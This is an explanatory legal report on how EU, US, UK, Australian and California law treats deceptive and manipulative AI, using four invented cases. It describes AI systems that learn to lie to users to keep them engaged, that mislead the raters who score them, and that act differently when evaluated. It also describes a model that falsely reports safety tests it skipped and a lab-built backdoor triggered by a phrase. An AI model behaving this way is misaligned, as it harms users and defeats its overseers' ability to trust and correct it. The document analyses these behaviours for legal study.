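# Laws on deceptive and manipulative AI in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and California

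## Which laws apply, and to what kind of deception

Two bodies of law govern AI systems that deceive or manipulate people. The older is general law against misleading people in trade, which covers chatbots as well as shop assistants and advertisements. The newer consists of statutes written for AI, some of which ban certain manipulative systems or require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, while others require developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage risk. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and California differ in how much they rely on each. The same false sentence from the same model may therefore break an AI statute in one place and a consumer law in another, or may break no law if only the developer's staff read it.

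### Deception and manipulation

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether through a false statement or a true but misleading one. For example, a shop with a full warehouse can list only two coats at a time, and its chatbot can then accurately tell customers that two are left on the page. Manipulation means influencing a choice by getting around a person's judgement, and it doesn't require a falsehood. For example, a chatbot may wait until a user is tired and upset before offering a subscription, even if everything it says is true.

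Neither definition mentions intent, and most of the laws discussed here do not require it either. (California's 2019 law on bots, which applies only where someone intends to mislead, is an exception.)

The EU's AI Act uses the terms "manipulative" and "deceptive" in its ban on harmful manipulation but defines neither. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 supply the missing definitions, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields summarises deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. One example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pass as a friend or relative. This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of deception, because the falsehood must also be intended to influence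 behaviour or actually influence it. Manipulative techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The guidelines carry weight but are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

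### Intended and learned deception

A company that wants a model to deceive can choose training data, instructions or rewards to produce that behaviour, which is training for deception. It can also instruct a finished model to lie, without changing its training.

Learned deception arises without any such aim. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the developer scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the score is the number of minutes a user stays in the conversation, and falsehoods keep people talking, training will favour falsehoods, whether or not anyone at the company notices.

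A user who reads a false message cannot tell whether an engineer asked for it. Any proof is in the company's training records and instructions, so it matters that the EU guidelines do not require proof of intent. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the ban can apply even where neither the provider nor the deployer meant to deceive. Under the guidelines, however, a model that invents facts is not a prohibited system for that reason alone if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

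### Training, internal use, release and use by a customer

The law treats the stages of developing and using a model very differently. First, the developer trains the model. Often the developer's staff then use it for their own work, which researchers call internal deployment. This stage can last for months. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The developer then releases the model to the public or to business customers. Finally, a customer such as a bank or a shop uses the model in its own dealings with people.

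The AI Act attaches its rules to the later stages. Its first article, in the copy kept by ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, announces harmonised rules for three things: placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Training is not on that list. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions on which much of the rest depends:

- Placing on the market is the first making available of a system or general-purpose model in the EU in the course of business, paid or free.
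- Putting into service is supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU.
- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. (Developers of general-purpose models are providers too, once they place the model on the market.)
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes.

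*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six kinds of actor in Article 3 of the Act. Those other than providers and deployers mostly have supply-chain roles, such as importer and distributor, and matter less for deception. One company can be both a provider and a deployer.

The Act may cover AI that a developer uses only internally. The words "for own use" in its definition of "putting into service" suggest that a developer who gives a system to its own staff in the EU has put it into service, and so has come under the Act. Pistillo favours that reading, but calls the question open and sets out the obstacles. The Act exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, and it exempts research, testing and development before release. It also distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is the working product around it. The definition of "putting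 into service" mentions only systems, as does the clause that brings providers within the Act's scope on that ground, although the recital on the research exemption also refers to models put into service. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable models, explicitly requires large frontier developers to deal with catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

### Who can be deceived

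Users are the obvious victims of deceptive AI, and consumer law protects them best, at least when they are buying something. A fabricated video can also deceive the wider public, reaching millions of people who never used the system that made it. Rules on marking AI-generated content are meant to protect them.

A model can also mislead its own developer, for example by reporting success on a task it did not do. Consumer law mostly does not apply here, because no consumer is buying anything. SB 53 is unusual in requiring developers to report some deception of this kind to the state as an incident. Finally, regulators can be misled, since they mostly learn about a model from the company that made it. The company may lie to them, or it may pass on false information because the model misled it.

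### Four cases

Four invented cases combine these distinctions in different ways.

In Case A, a company sells a companion chatbot, an AI that plays a friend or partner. In training, the company rewards the model for keeping users in conversation. The model learns to tell falsehoods to users who try to leave, for instance that it will lose all memory of them if they log off. The deception is learned, because nobody asked for it. In the EU, the company is the provider and probably also the deployer, since customers who chat for private purposes do not count as deployers.

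In Case B, a retailer rents a sales chatbot from a software firm and instructs it to tell shoppers that an item has almost sold out, regardless of stock. Only the retailer intends the deception, and nobody trained the model for it. The software firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

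In Case C, a frontier developer large enough to fall under SB 53's strictest duties lets its engineers in California and Dublin use a new model for some months before release. The model tells them it has run safety tests that it actually skipped, and they rely on this. Nobody trained the model to make false claims, and nobody outside the company has used it.

In Case D, a laboratory trains a model to give false answers whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt. It does this to test whether its detection methods will catch the behaviour. It publishes the results and never releases the model. The laboratory has deliberately trained the model to deceive, but it is hard to name a victim, since the researchers know what they have built.

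### The five legal systems

The EU has one AI statute, the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state and also binds providers based elsewhere who sell into the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from systems with no special requirements to nine banned practices. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, with additional ones for the most capable models. Older laws still apply, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading consumers, and the Digital Services Act, which prohibits manipulative design on online platforms.

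The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Its main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Commission (FTC) explained how it reads "deceptive" in an October 1983 letter to Congress, reprinted by the advertisers' association ANA (2024). States have their own consumer laws and, increasingly, AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this patchwork to outlast the November midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is in dispute. A bipartisan draft bill would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC, in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No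 President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), argues that neither the president nor an agency can preempt state AI laws.

California, more than the other jurisdictions in this report, has passed separate AI statutes for separate problems. One covers bots that hide that they are bots to sell something or win a vote, another covers companion chatbots, and a third requires large generative AI services to help people trace AI-made content. A fourth, SB 53, covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a foundation model using more than a set amount of computing power. A company can fall under several of these laws or none.

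The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Businesses that use chatbots to deceive consumers are subject to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices make no special provision for AI. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The Australian Consumer Law similarly prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and it is broad enough to cover chatbots without amendment. The government's guidance on responsible AI is voluntary.

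### What is in force in December 2026

The EU changed the AI Act's dates this summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, and it entered into force on 27 July. The AI Act dates below follow the amended text and agree with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

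| Where | Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: bans, including harmful manipulation | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU | AI Act: transparency rules (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026; generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
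| EU | AI Act: ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU | AI Act: most duties for high-risk systems | Not yet: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force, through national laws, since December 2007 |
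| US | FTC Act, section 5 | In force; the words on deceptive practices date from 1938 |
| California | Bot disclosure law (SB 1001) | In force since 1 July 2019 |
| California | Companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | Frontier developer law (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | In force since 2 August 2026, the date set by a 2025 amendment |
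| UK | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, unfair commercial practices | In force since 6 April 2025 |
| Australia | Australian Consumer Law | In force since 1 January 2011 |

The Omnibus's best-known change delays the high-risk duties by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect for their category are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the reform as mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time.

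The delay matters less for deception than the headlines suggested. Companion and sales chatbots are not in themselves on the high-risk lists, though one that read emotions from a user's face or voice could be. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, and that the transparency rules still start in August 2026, apart from the short grace period for marking. Cases A and B depend on these parts of the Act.

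### The order of questions

A reader with a real case can ask these questions about it in order. The answers to the first three determine which of the others are worth asking.

1. At what stage did the deception happen: in training, in internal use, or after release? If the model never left the laboratory, as in case D, most of the remaining questions fall away.
2. Whom did the system deceive, in which country, and was the rule in force there on that day?
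3. Who developed the system, who used it on others, and what did each of them intend or know?
4. Does the EU's ban on harmful manipulation cover it?
5. Did it mislead a consumer, under the general law of the place?
6. Did someone have a duty to tell the person that they were talking to a machine?
7. Did someone have a duty to mark the content as AI-generated?
8. Did the developer have to test the model for this behaviour?
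9. Did the developer have to publish safety information, and was what it published true?
10. Did anyone have to report the incident, and to whom?
11. Which authority or private person can enforce the rule, and in the United States, has federal law displaced it?

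## Checking a system against the EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the EU's most direct rule against deceptive AI, but deceiving someone is not enough to break it. A chatbot can lie to a million people without breaching it, provided the lies are unlikely to do anyone serious harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) splits the article into four conditions, all of which a case must meet. It also requires a causal link, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition:

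1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
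5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally enacted them in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Paragraph numbers here follow the February text. Paragraph 57 calls for a narrow reading of every ban in Article 5, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's highest fines. Doubtful cases therefore favour the company. The examples in the guidelines are only indicative, and each case needs its own assessment, a point that Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats in *Prohibited practices*.

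### Placing on the market, putting into service or use

Commercial cases rarely fail on the first condition. A provider can place a system on the market through a website, a programming interface, a download or a physical product. "Use" covers the rest of the system's life, including unforeseeable misuse. A deployer who uses a system for a prohibited purpose is liable even if the supplier's contract forbade it. Open-source release exempts some systems from other parts of the Act, but not from the bans.

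Case D fails here because the Act exempts research and development before release. Case C is a closer call, because paragraph 13 reads "putting into service" as covering in-house development and deployment, such as a public authority building a fraud-scoring system for itself. This supports the view that a developer who hands a new system to its engineers in Dublin has put it into service. An authority would still have to establish the other conditions, including significant harm.

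### What counts as a technique

The second condition is met if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The Commission's examples include showing images too briefly to register, masking speech with other sounds, drawing attention away from something and altering a user's sense of time. Purposefully manipulative techniques include playing background audio that makes users anxious and tailoring messages to one person's weaknesses. The ban covers these techniques even when a user notices them but can't resist them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

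Ordinary persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by how open the influence is and whose interests it serves. A company is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to help them better, but manipulating them if it secretly infers when they are most likely to buy and offers a higher price at that moment. Even subliminal cues can be acceptable, for instance in a language-learning app whose users know about them and freely agree. An investigator therefore needs to establish what the system did and what its users knew. The company's instructions to the model, its conversation logs and its design documents are the obvious places to look.

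Some critics think this condition lets accurate but misleading output escape the ban. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe chatbots that can mislead users without saying anything false, by flattering them, framing a question selectively or slipping product recommendations into apparently neutral answers. They argue that the ban misses such conduct because it covers only manipulation that is intentional and subliminal.

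This account of the guidelines is mistaken. Subliminal influence is only one of the three alternatives, and the definition of deceptive techniques covers misleading as well as false information. Paragraph 80 also cites *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, to show that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The shop that truthfully reports two coats on the page while its warehouse is full could therefore meet the second condition. Most of the examples that trouble Li and colleagues do escape the ban, but that is because a flattering answer or an unwanted product tip rarely causes significant harm.

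### Whether anyone has to intend it

The Commission interprets the ban as covering manipulation that no human intended. Paragraph 69 describes two ways a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Its training data may contain many examples of manipulation, or, during reinforcement learning from human feedback, it may learn to mislead the people who score its answers into giving higher scores. Paragraph 73 adds that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on its task.

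The same paragraph also describes a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it once the evaluation ends. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight. Even so, the Commission says it "may" fall under the ban, and only if significant harm is reasonably likely.

The Act's wording does not fully fit this reading. The third condition is met by either an "objective" or an "effect", and an effect can occur without intention. But the second condition contains the word "purposefully". A provider could argue that the reference to effects applies only to the distortion of behaviour, and that someone must still have intended the technique to be manipulative. The recitals do not fully answer this argument. Under them, neither the provider nor the deployer needs to intend significant harm, but a company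 can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them.

Li and colleagues read "purposefully" as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object that the word attributes a guilty mind to a statistical process, and so directs enforcement towards what the system "intended". They propose that authorities ask which patterns of output a configuration produced and who configured it.

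The guidelines already go some way towards that. Paragraph 67 defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to, or that "objectively aim" to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. An authority can judge an objective aim from a pattern of outputs. Paragraph 63 also lists deceptive techniques separately, without the word "purposefully", so a case that rests on false statements may avoid the problem altogether. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could disagree, but the Commission's reading is more convincing. If a human purpose were necessary, the ban would miss most manipulation that systems learn by themselves, and the words about effects would add little.

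The Commission reads the ban as excluding systems whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A generative model that invents facts may also fall outside the ban. A warning to users helps, but the Commission also expects safeguards that minimise false output. The provider must not intend the system for sensitive settings such as health, education or elections, and no one may deploy it there.

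The guidelines do not define "incidental". One workable test is whether the falsehoods help the system do what its training rewarded. A chatbot's random errors about dates do not help it do that, but errors that cluster when users try to cancel, and that keep them from cancelling, are hard to describe as incidental.

### Material distortion of behaviour

The third condition is a substantial effect on people's decisions. The Commission borrows its method for assessing this from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on misleading consumers. Under that directive, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. It does not have to prove that anyone actually decided differently. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair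 even an average consumer's decisions.

Under the AI Act, a system is assessed by its effect on the average member of the affected group. If the system tailors its messages to each user, that average may not be informative, so the Commission allows an authority to examine the effect on a particular person.

The best evidence may come from the company's own tests, since many online businesses compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. If the version with a false message keeps noticeably more people in the conversation, the difference measures how much the message distorts users' behaviour. Without such a test, an authority can use scientific studies of similar techniques and what is known about the system's real-life effects.

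The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into excessive exercise without rest or water, although its provider wanted to make them healthier. The ban still applies if users can be expected to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and if the provider took no suitable precautions. This condition is not met if the influence was slight, or if people would have made the same choice anyway.

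### Significant harm

Everyday deception usually fails on the fourth condition. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission lists several things to weigh:

- how severe the harm is
- its context, and whether it builds up over time
- its scale and intensity
- how vulnerable the people affected are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count as significant harm, while encouragement to self-harm passes the threshold. Scale counts, but paragraph 91 states that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, so an authority probably cannot add up many trivial losses to make one significant harm.

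Companion chatbots are used as examples of both prohibited and lawful systems. The app in paragraph 88 uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially causing significant harm. The app in paragraph 134 is also human-like and keeps users more engaged, but it uses no other manipulative technique likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, and it is lawful. The two apps differ in their effects on users, which a regulator cannot determine from the design alone.

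Several writers consider the threshold too high. Li and colleagues argue that it misses subtle manipulation that gradually weakens users' judgement without causing obvious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum also calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. One good reply is that likely harm is enough, so an authority can act before anyone suffers. Another is that psychological harm can count even if it accumulates slowly. A high threshold is also reasonable for a rule that carries the Act's heaviest fines when other laws cover lesser wrongs.

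The last reply works best for shopping. A free chatbot might shift many people's political opinions slightly by misleading them. The Commission's account of distorted decisions includes forming opinions, but no single user would suffer significant harm. Consumer law also helps little if the user is not making a decision as a consumer. Rules on political advertising may cover part of the gap, but not every political conversation is an advertisement.

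### The causal link and the provider's precautions

Causation is hardest to show when the user was already unwell. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) applies the ban to the case of a Belgian man who took his own life after talking to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. His widow blamed the conversations. Krook doubts that a case would succeed, because the man was already in despair and it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. Showing that the chatbot manipulated him "purposefully" would be even harder.

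This objection is strong when a claim concerns one death, but an authority enforcing the ban must assess whether the system is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and it can examine thousands of conversations to do so. Krook, whose analysis relies partly on a 2023 draft of the Act's recitals, also accepts that such harms are now arguably foreseeable because earlier cases are on the public record.

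The Commission's causal test includes whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it (paragraph 94). Harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life. Providers of companion chatbots will often argue that such events caused the harm, and the strength of that argument will depend on whether users with similar lives fared worse after using the product.

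Paragraphs 39 to 41 apply the same idea to general-purpose chatbots, which people can use for almost anything. Before release, the provider should:

- design the chatbot safely and build in technical safeguards against manipulation that it can reasonably foresee
- make those safeguards effective and verifiable, as far as is feasible and proportionate
- exclude prohibited uses in its contracts with deployers
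- explain the system's limits and the human oversight it needs
- give users suitable information and control

The Commission expects providers to keep their systems compliant throughout their lifecycle and to act when they learn that a deployer is misusing one. It does not expect them to monitor everything deployers do. Deployers must not bypass the provider's safeguards. The provider need not make every misuse impossible, but it should be able to show that it looked for harmful manipulation and tried to prevent it.

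### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, whether actual or reasonably likely. But an authority does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these people may already be less able to make informed decisions or protect themselves.

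The age category covers children and older people. In one of the Commission's examples, a toy praises a child for completing increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture. In another, a system aims deceptive offers at older people whose cognitive abilities have declined. The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty, and can include people in temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. An algorithm that aims predatory loans at people in low-income postcodes exploits their economic situation.

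Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it, but a system that exploits loneliness can still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Accidental bias against a poor or disabled group is not automatically exploitation. For people in a specific social or economic situation, it can count as exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely and does nothing to correct it.

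A system may appear to fall under both Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b). The Commission then looks at the dominant aspect. If the technique would work on anybody, Article 5(1)(a) applies, and the extra harm to vulnerable users counts under that provision. If the system targets one of the protected groups, Article 5(1)(b) applies.

### The lower thresholds of consumer and platform law

Many deceptions that Article 5 does not cover break older EU rules. Neither the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive nor Article 25 of the Digital Services Act requires significant harm. Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend.

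| Rule | Who must comply | What an authority must show | Significant harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts behaviour | Yes, actual or reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers | Exploitation of age, disability or hardship that materially distorts behaviour | Yes, actual or reasonably likely |
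| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase or contract | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Providers of online platforms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their free and informed choice | No |

The AI Act is broader in that it also protects people who are not buying anything, but the directive is much easier to enforce against an ordinary commercial lie. The same conduct can break both laws. The Commission treats compliance with other relevant law, including consumer law, as a sign, though not proof, that a practice is not manipulative or deceptive under the AI Act. Complying with the AI Act's ban is no defence under the directive.

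Article 25 is of limited use against chatbots. It binds only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which excludes many companion apps and shops. Li and colleagues add that it concerns interface design more than the content of an answer, so it does not clearly cover a falsehood in a chatbot's reply. Data-protection law also takes precedence over it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and so does the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive where that directive covers the practice.

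### Case A: the companion that lies to keep users talking

The company sells its companion chatbot in the EU, which satisfies the first condition. The chatbot also uses a deceptive technique when it lies to departing users about losing its memory of them. The company did not ask for this, but paragraph 73 covers deception that a system learns because deceiving people improves its performance, which here means the time users spend in conversation.

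The company's best defence at this stage is that the behaviour is incidental. An investigator can test that by comparing how often the chatbot makes the false claim when users say goodbye with how often it does so at other times. A large difference would be hard to explain as random error. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not help the company much, since the exception for invented facts also calls for safeguards.

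Material distortion is fairly easy to establish if users who hear the falsehood stay when similar users who don't hear it leave. The case then depends on whether the harm is significant. Another twenty minutes of chat is not, but if users lose sleep night after night, withdraw from friends or become seriously distressed when they try to stop, the case resembles the unlawful companion app in paragraph 88. An authority would need complaints, usage records and probably clinical evidence to show this. The company could hardly call such dependency unforeseeable, because the Commission described it in guidelines available since February 2025. If the company also failed to check how its model was earning the reward, it could point to few precautions.

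The ban probably applies if there is good evidence of dependency and probably doesn't otherwise, however unpleasant the falsehood. If the company aims the product at teenagers, Article 5(1)(b) is the better legal basis. The Commission's examples for that provision include a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. For adults, an authority could use the consumer directive, since a false claim about how the product works may well persuade a subscriber to keep paying.

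### Case B: the sales chatbot that invents scarcity

The retailer uses the chatbot on EU shoppers, so it meets the first condition as a deployer. Telling shoppers that a well-stocked item has almost sold out is a deceptive technique, and the retailer's written instruction proves its objective. Some shoppers will buy in haste or stop comparing prices, so an authority could reasonably find that the chatbot materially distorts their behaviour.

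The case then fails on harm. A shopper who buys an unnecessary coat, or pays somewhat too much for it, has not suffered significant financial harm. Even if the retailer has done this to a hundred thousand people, the effect on each is small. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) therefore almost certainly does not prohibit the system.

The result could change if the chatbot used the same false urgency to sell risky investments and customers put their savings into them, because the harm could then be significant and easy to foresee. If the retailer aimed the offers at older people with declining memories, Article 5(1)(b) would apply instead.

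Whether the software firm has broken the ban depends on its own conduct. In the original case, it has not, because it supplied an ordinary sales chatbot that was not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In the investment version, an authority would ask whether the firm could have foreseen such instructions, whether its contract excluded them, whether it built in feasible safeguards and what it did once it learned of the misuse. A contract clause would help the firm, but the Commission also expects technical safeguards where they are feasible.

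The retailer's false stock claim can break EU law even if it isn't selling investments. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers about a product's characteristics, including its availability. An authority would only need to show that the claim was likely to make an average shopper buy something they otherwise would not have bought. It would not have to prove that any particular shopper did so, or that anyone suffered serious harm.

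## Checking a system against consumer law in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have no general ban on manipulative AI, so they regulate it mainly through their rules against misleading people in trade. Those rules apply to any technology and, unlike the EU's ban, don't require significant harm. They apply only in commercial settings, and usually only when a consumer is involved.

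The same legal tests apply when a company lies about its AI, for instance by advertising a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, and when its AI deceives customers, as in Cases A and B. Nearly all enforcement so far concerns what companies say about their products, so anyone judging a deceptive chatbot has to work from a few decisions, some guidance and the general tests.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

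Deception and unfairness are separate grounds under section 5, and the FTC needs to prove only one. Under its 1983 letter to Congress, which the agency restated in the Federal Register (2016), a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A company makes a representation, omits something or engages in some other practice.
2. This is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
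3. It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product or service.

The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim or prove loss separately. It treats injury as likely once a claim is material, because consumers who knew the truth might well have chosen differently. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's perspective, so a chatbot for teenagers must not mislead a reasonable teenager.

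Deception under section 5 differs from deception in the ordinary sense. A falsehood is deceptive only if it would affect someone's dealings with a product, however many people believe it, and a misleading advertisement can be deceptive even if nobody believed it.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove a falsehood to use this ground, so it could cover a chatbot that waits until a user is exhausted before making an offer. The hard part is proving the injury. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, whereas the EU guidelines on the AI Act probably rule out adding up trivial losses. But under the same statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair,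 which matters for companion chatbots.

### California's general statutes

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. "Unlawful" covers breaches of almost any other law. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent", the plaintiff only has to show that it was likely to deceive the public.

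The False Advertising Law prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services. It applies if the company knew that a statement was untrue or misleading, or would have known with reasonable care. Private plaintiffs under either statute must have lost money or property, but public prosecutors don't have to show that anyone did.

### Unfair commercial practices in the United Kingdom

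The UK's rules descend from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 restates them. For most practices, an authority must show that a trader did one of four things:

- gave false or misleading information, or presented true information in a way likely to deceive
- left out, hid or obscured information that consumers needed
- used harassment, coercion or undue influence
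- fell short of the care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that business

The authority must also show that this was likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The term is broad but always concerns a product. It covers whether to buy, on what terms, whether to keep the product and whether to use a contractual right such as cancellation.

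The Act also lists 32 practices that are unfair whatever their effect on the average consumer. One is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush people into a decision. Another entry covers fake reviews, including services that help traders obtain them.

### Sections 18 and 29 of the Australian Consumer Law

Section 18 is the broadest of these rules. It prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. It applies even when no consumer or purchase is involved, so one business can sue another under it.

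The conduct must still have a tendency to lead someone into error. In *Peters v Microsoft*, a man sought damages over three alleged representations in emails about his idea for browser security. The Federal Court dismissed the claim because he had no reasonable prospect of proving such a tendency, according to *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026). The case did not involve AI, but someone suing over a chatbot's answer would also have to prove that the answer had this tendency.

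Section 29 prohibits false or misleading representations about listed subjects, in connection with supplying or promoting goods or services. The list includes quality, price, testimonials, performance and benefits. Section 29 overlaps heavily with section 18, but the regulator often prefers it because courts can impose civil penalties for breaches of section 29 and not of section 18.

### Australia's ban on unfair trading practices

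Australia has also passed a rule against manipulation that does not depend on misleading anyone. The Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Act became law on 2 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Sparke Helmore's *Fair enough*. It prohibits conduct in connection with supplying goods or services to a consumer if the conduct meets two conditions:

1. It manipulates the consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, or is likely to do either.
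2. It causes the consumer detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) quotes the explanatory memorandum, which describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes consumers' behaviour against their interests. Manipulation may exploit common cognitive biases, and it need not be dishonest. Detriment can be wasted time, frustration or reduced choice. Legitimate and generally accepted sales practices remain lawful, and the ban does not protect business customers.

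Business groups objected to how much this could cover. The Australian Industry Group argued that counting wasted time as detriment would leave companies unsure whether common marketing, such as urgency messages, was lawful. A committee of the Law Council of Australia doubted that the existing law had a gap. Consumer groups, by contrast, complained that the draft did not plainly state that companies must not act unfairly.

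Section 18 does leave a gap, at least for AI, because a chatbot can push people into purchases without misleading them, by choosing which true statements to make to each customer and when. The industry group has a point about uncertainty, though, because the Act does not define where ordinary salesmanship ends, and courts will have to work that out.

### Companies that lie about their AI

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The sellers promised that AI would help customers earn money from online shops, and FTC staff treated these cases as an old kind of fraud. A fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. In all four cases, people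 at the company made the false claims.

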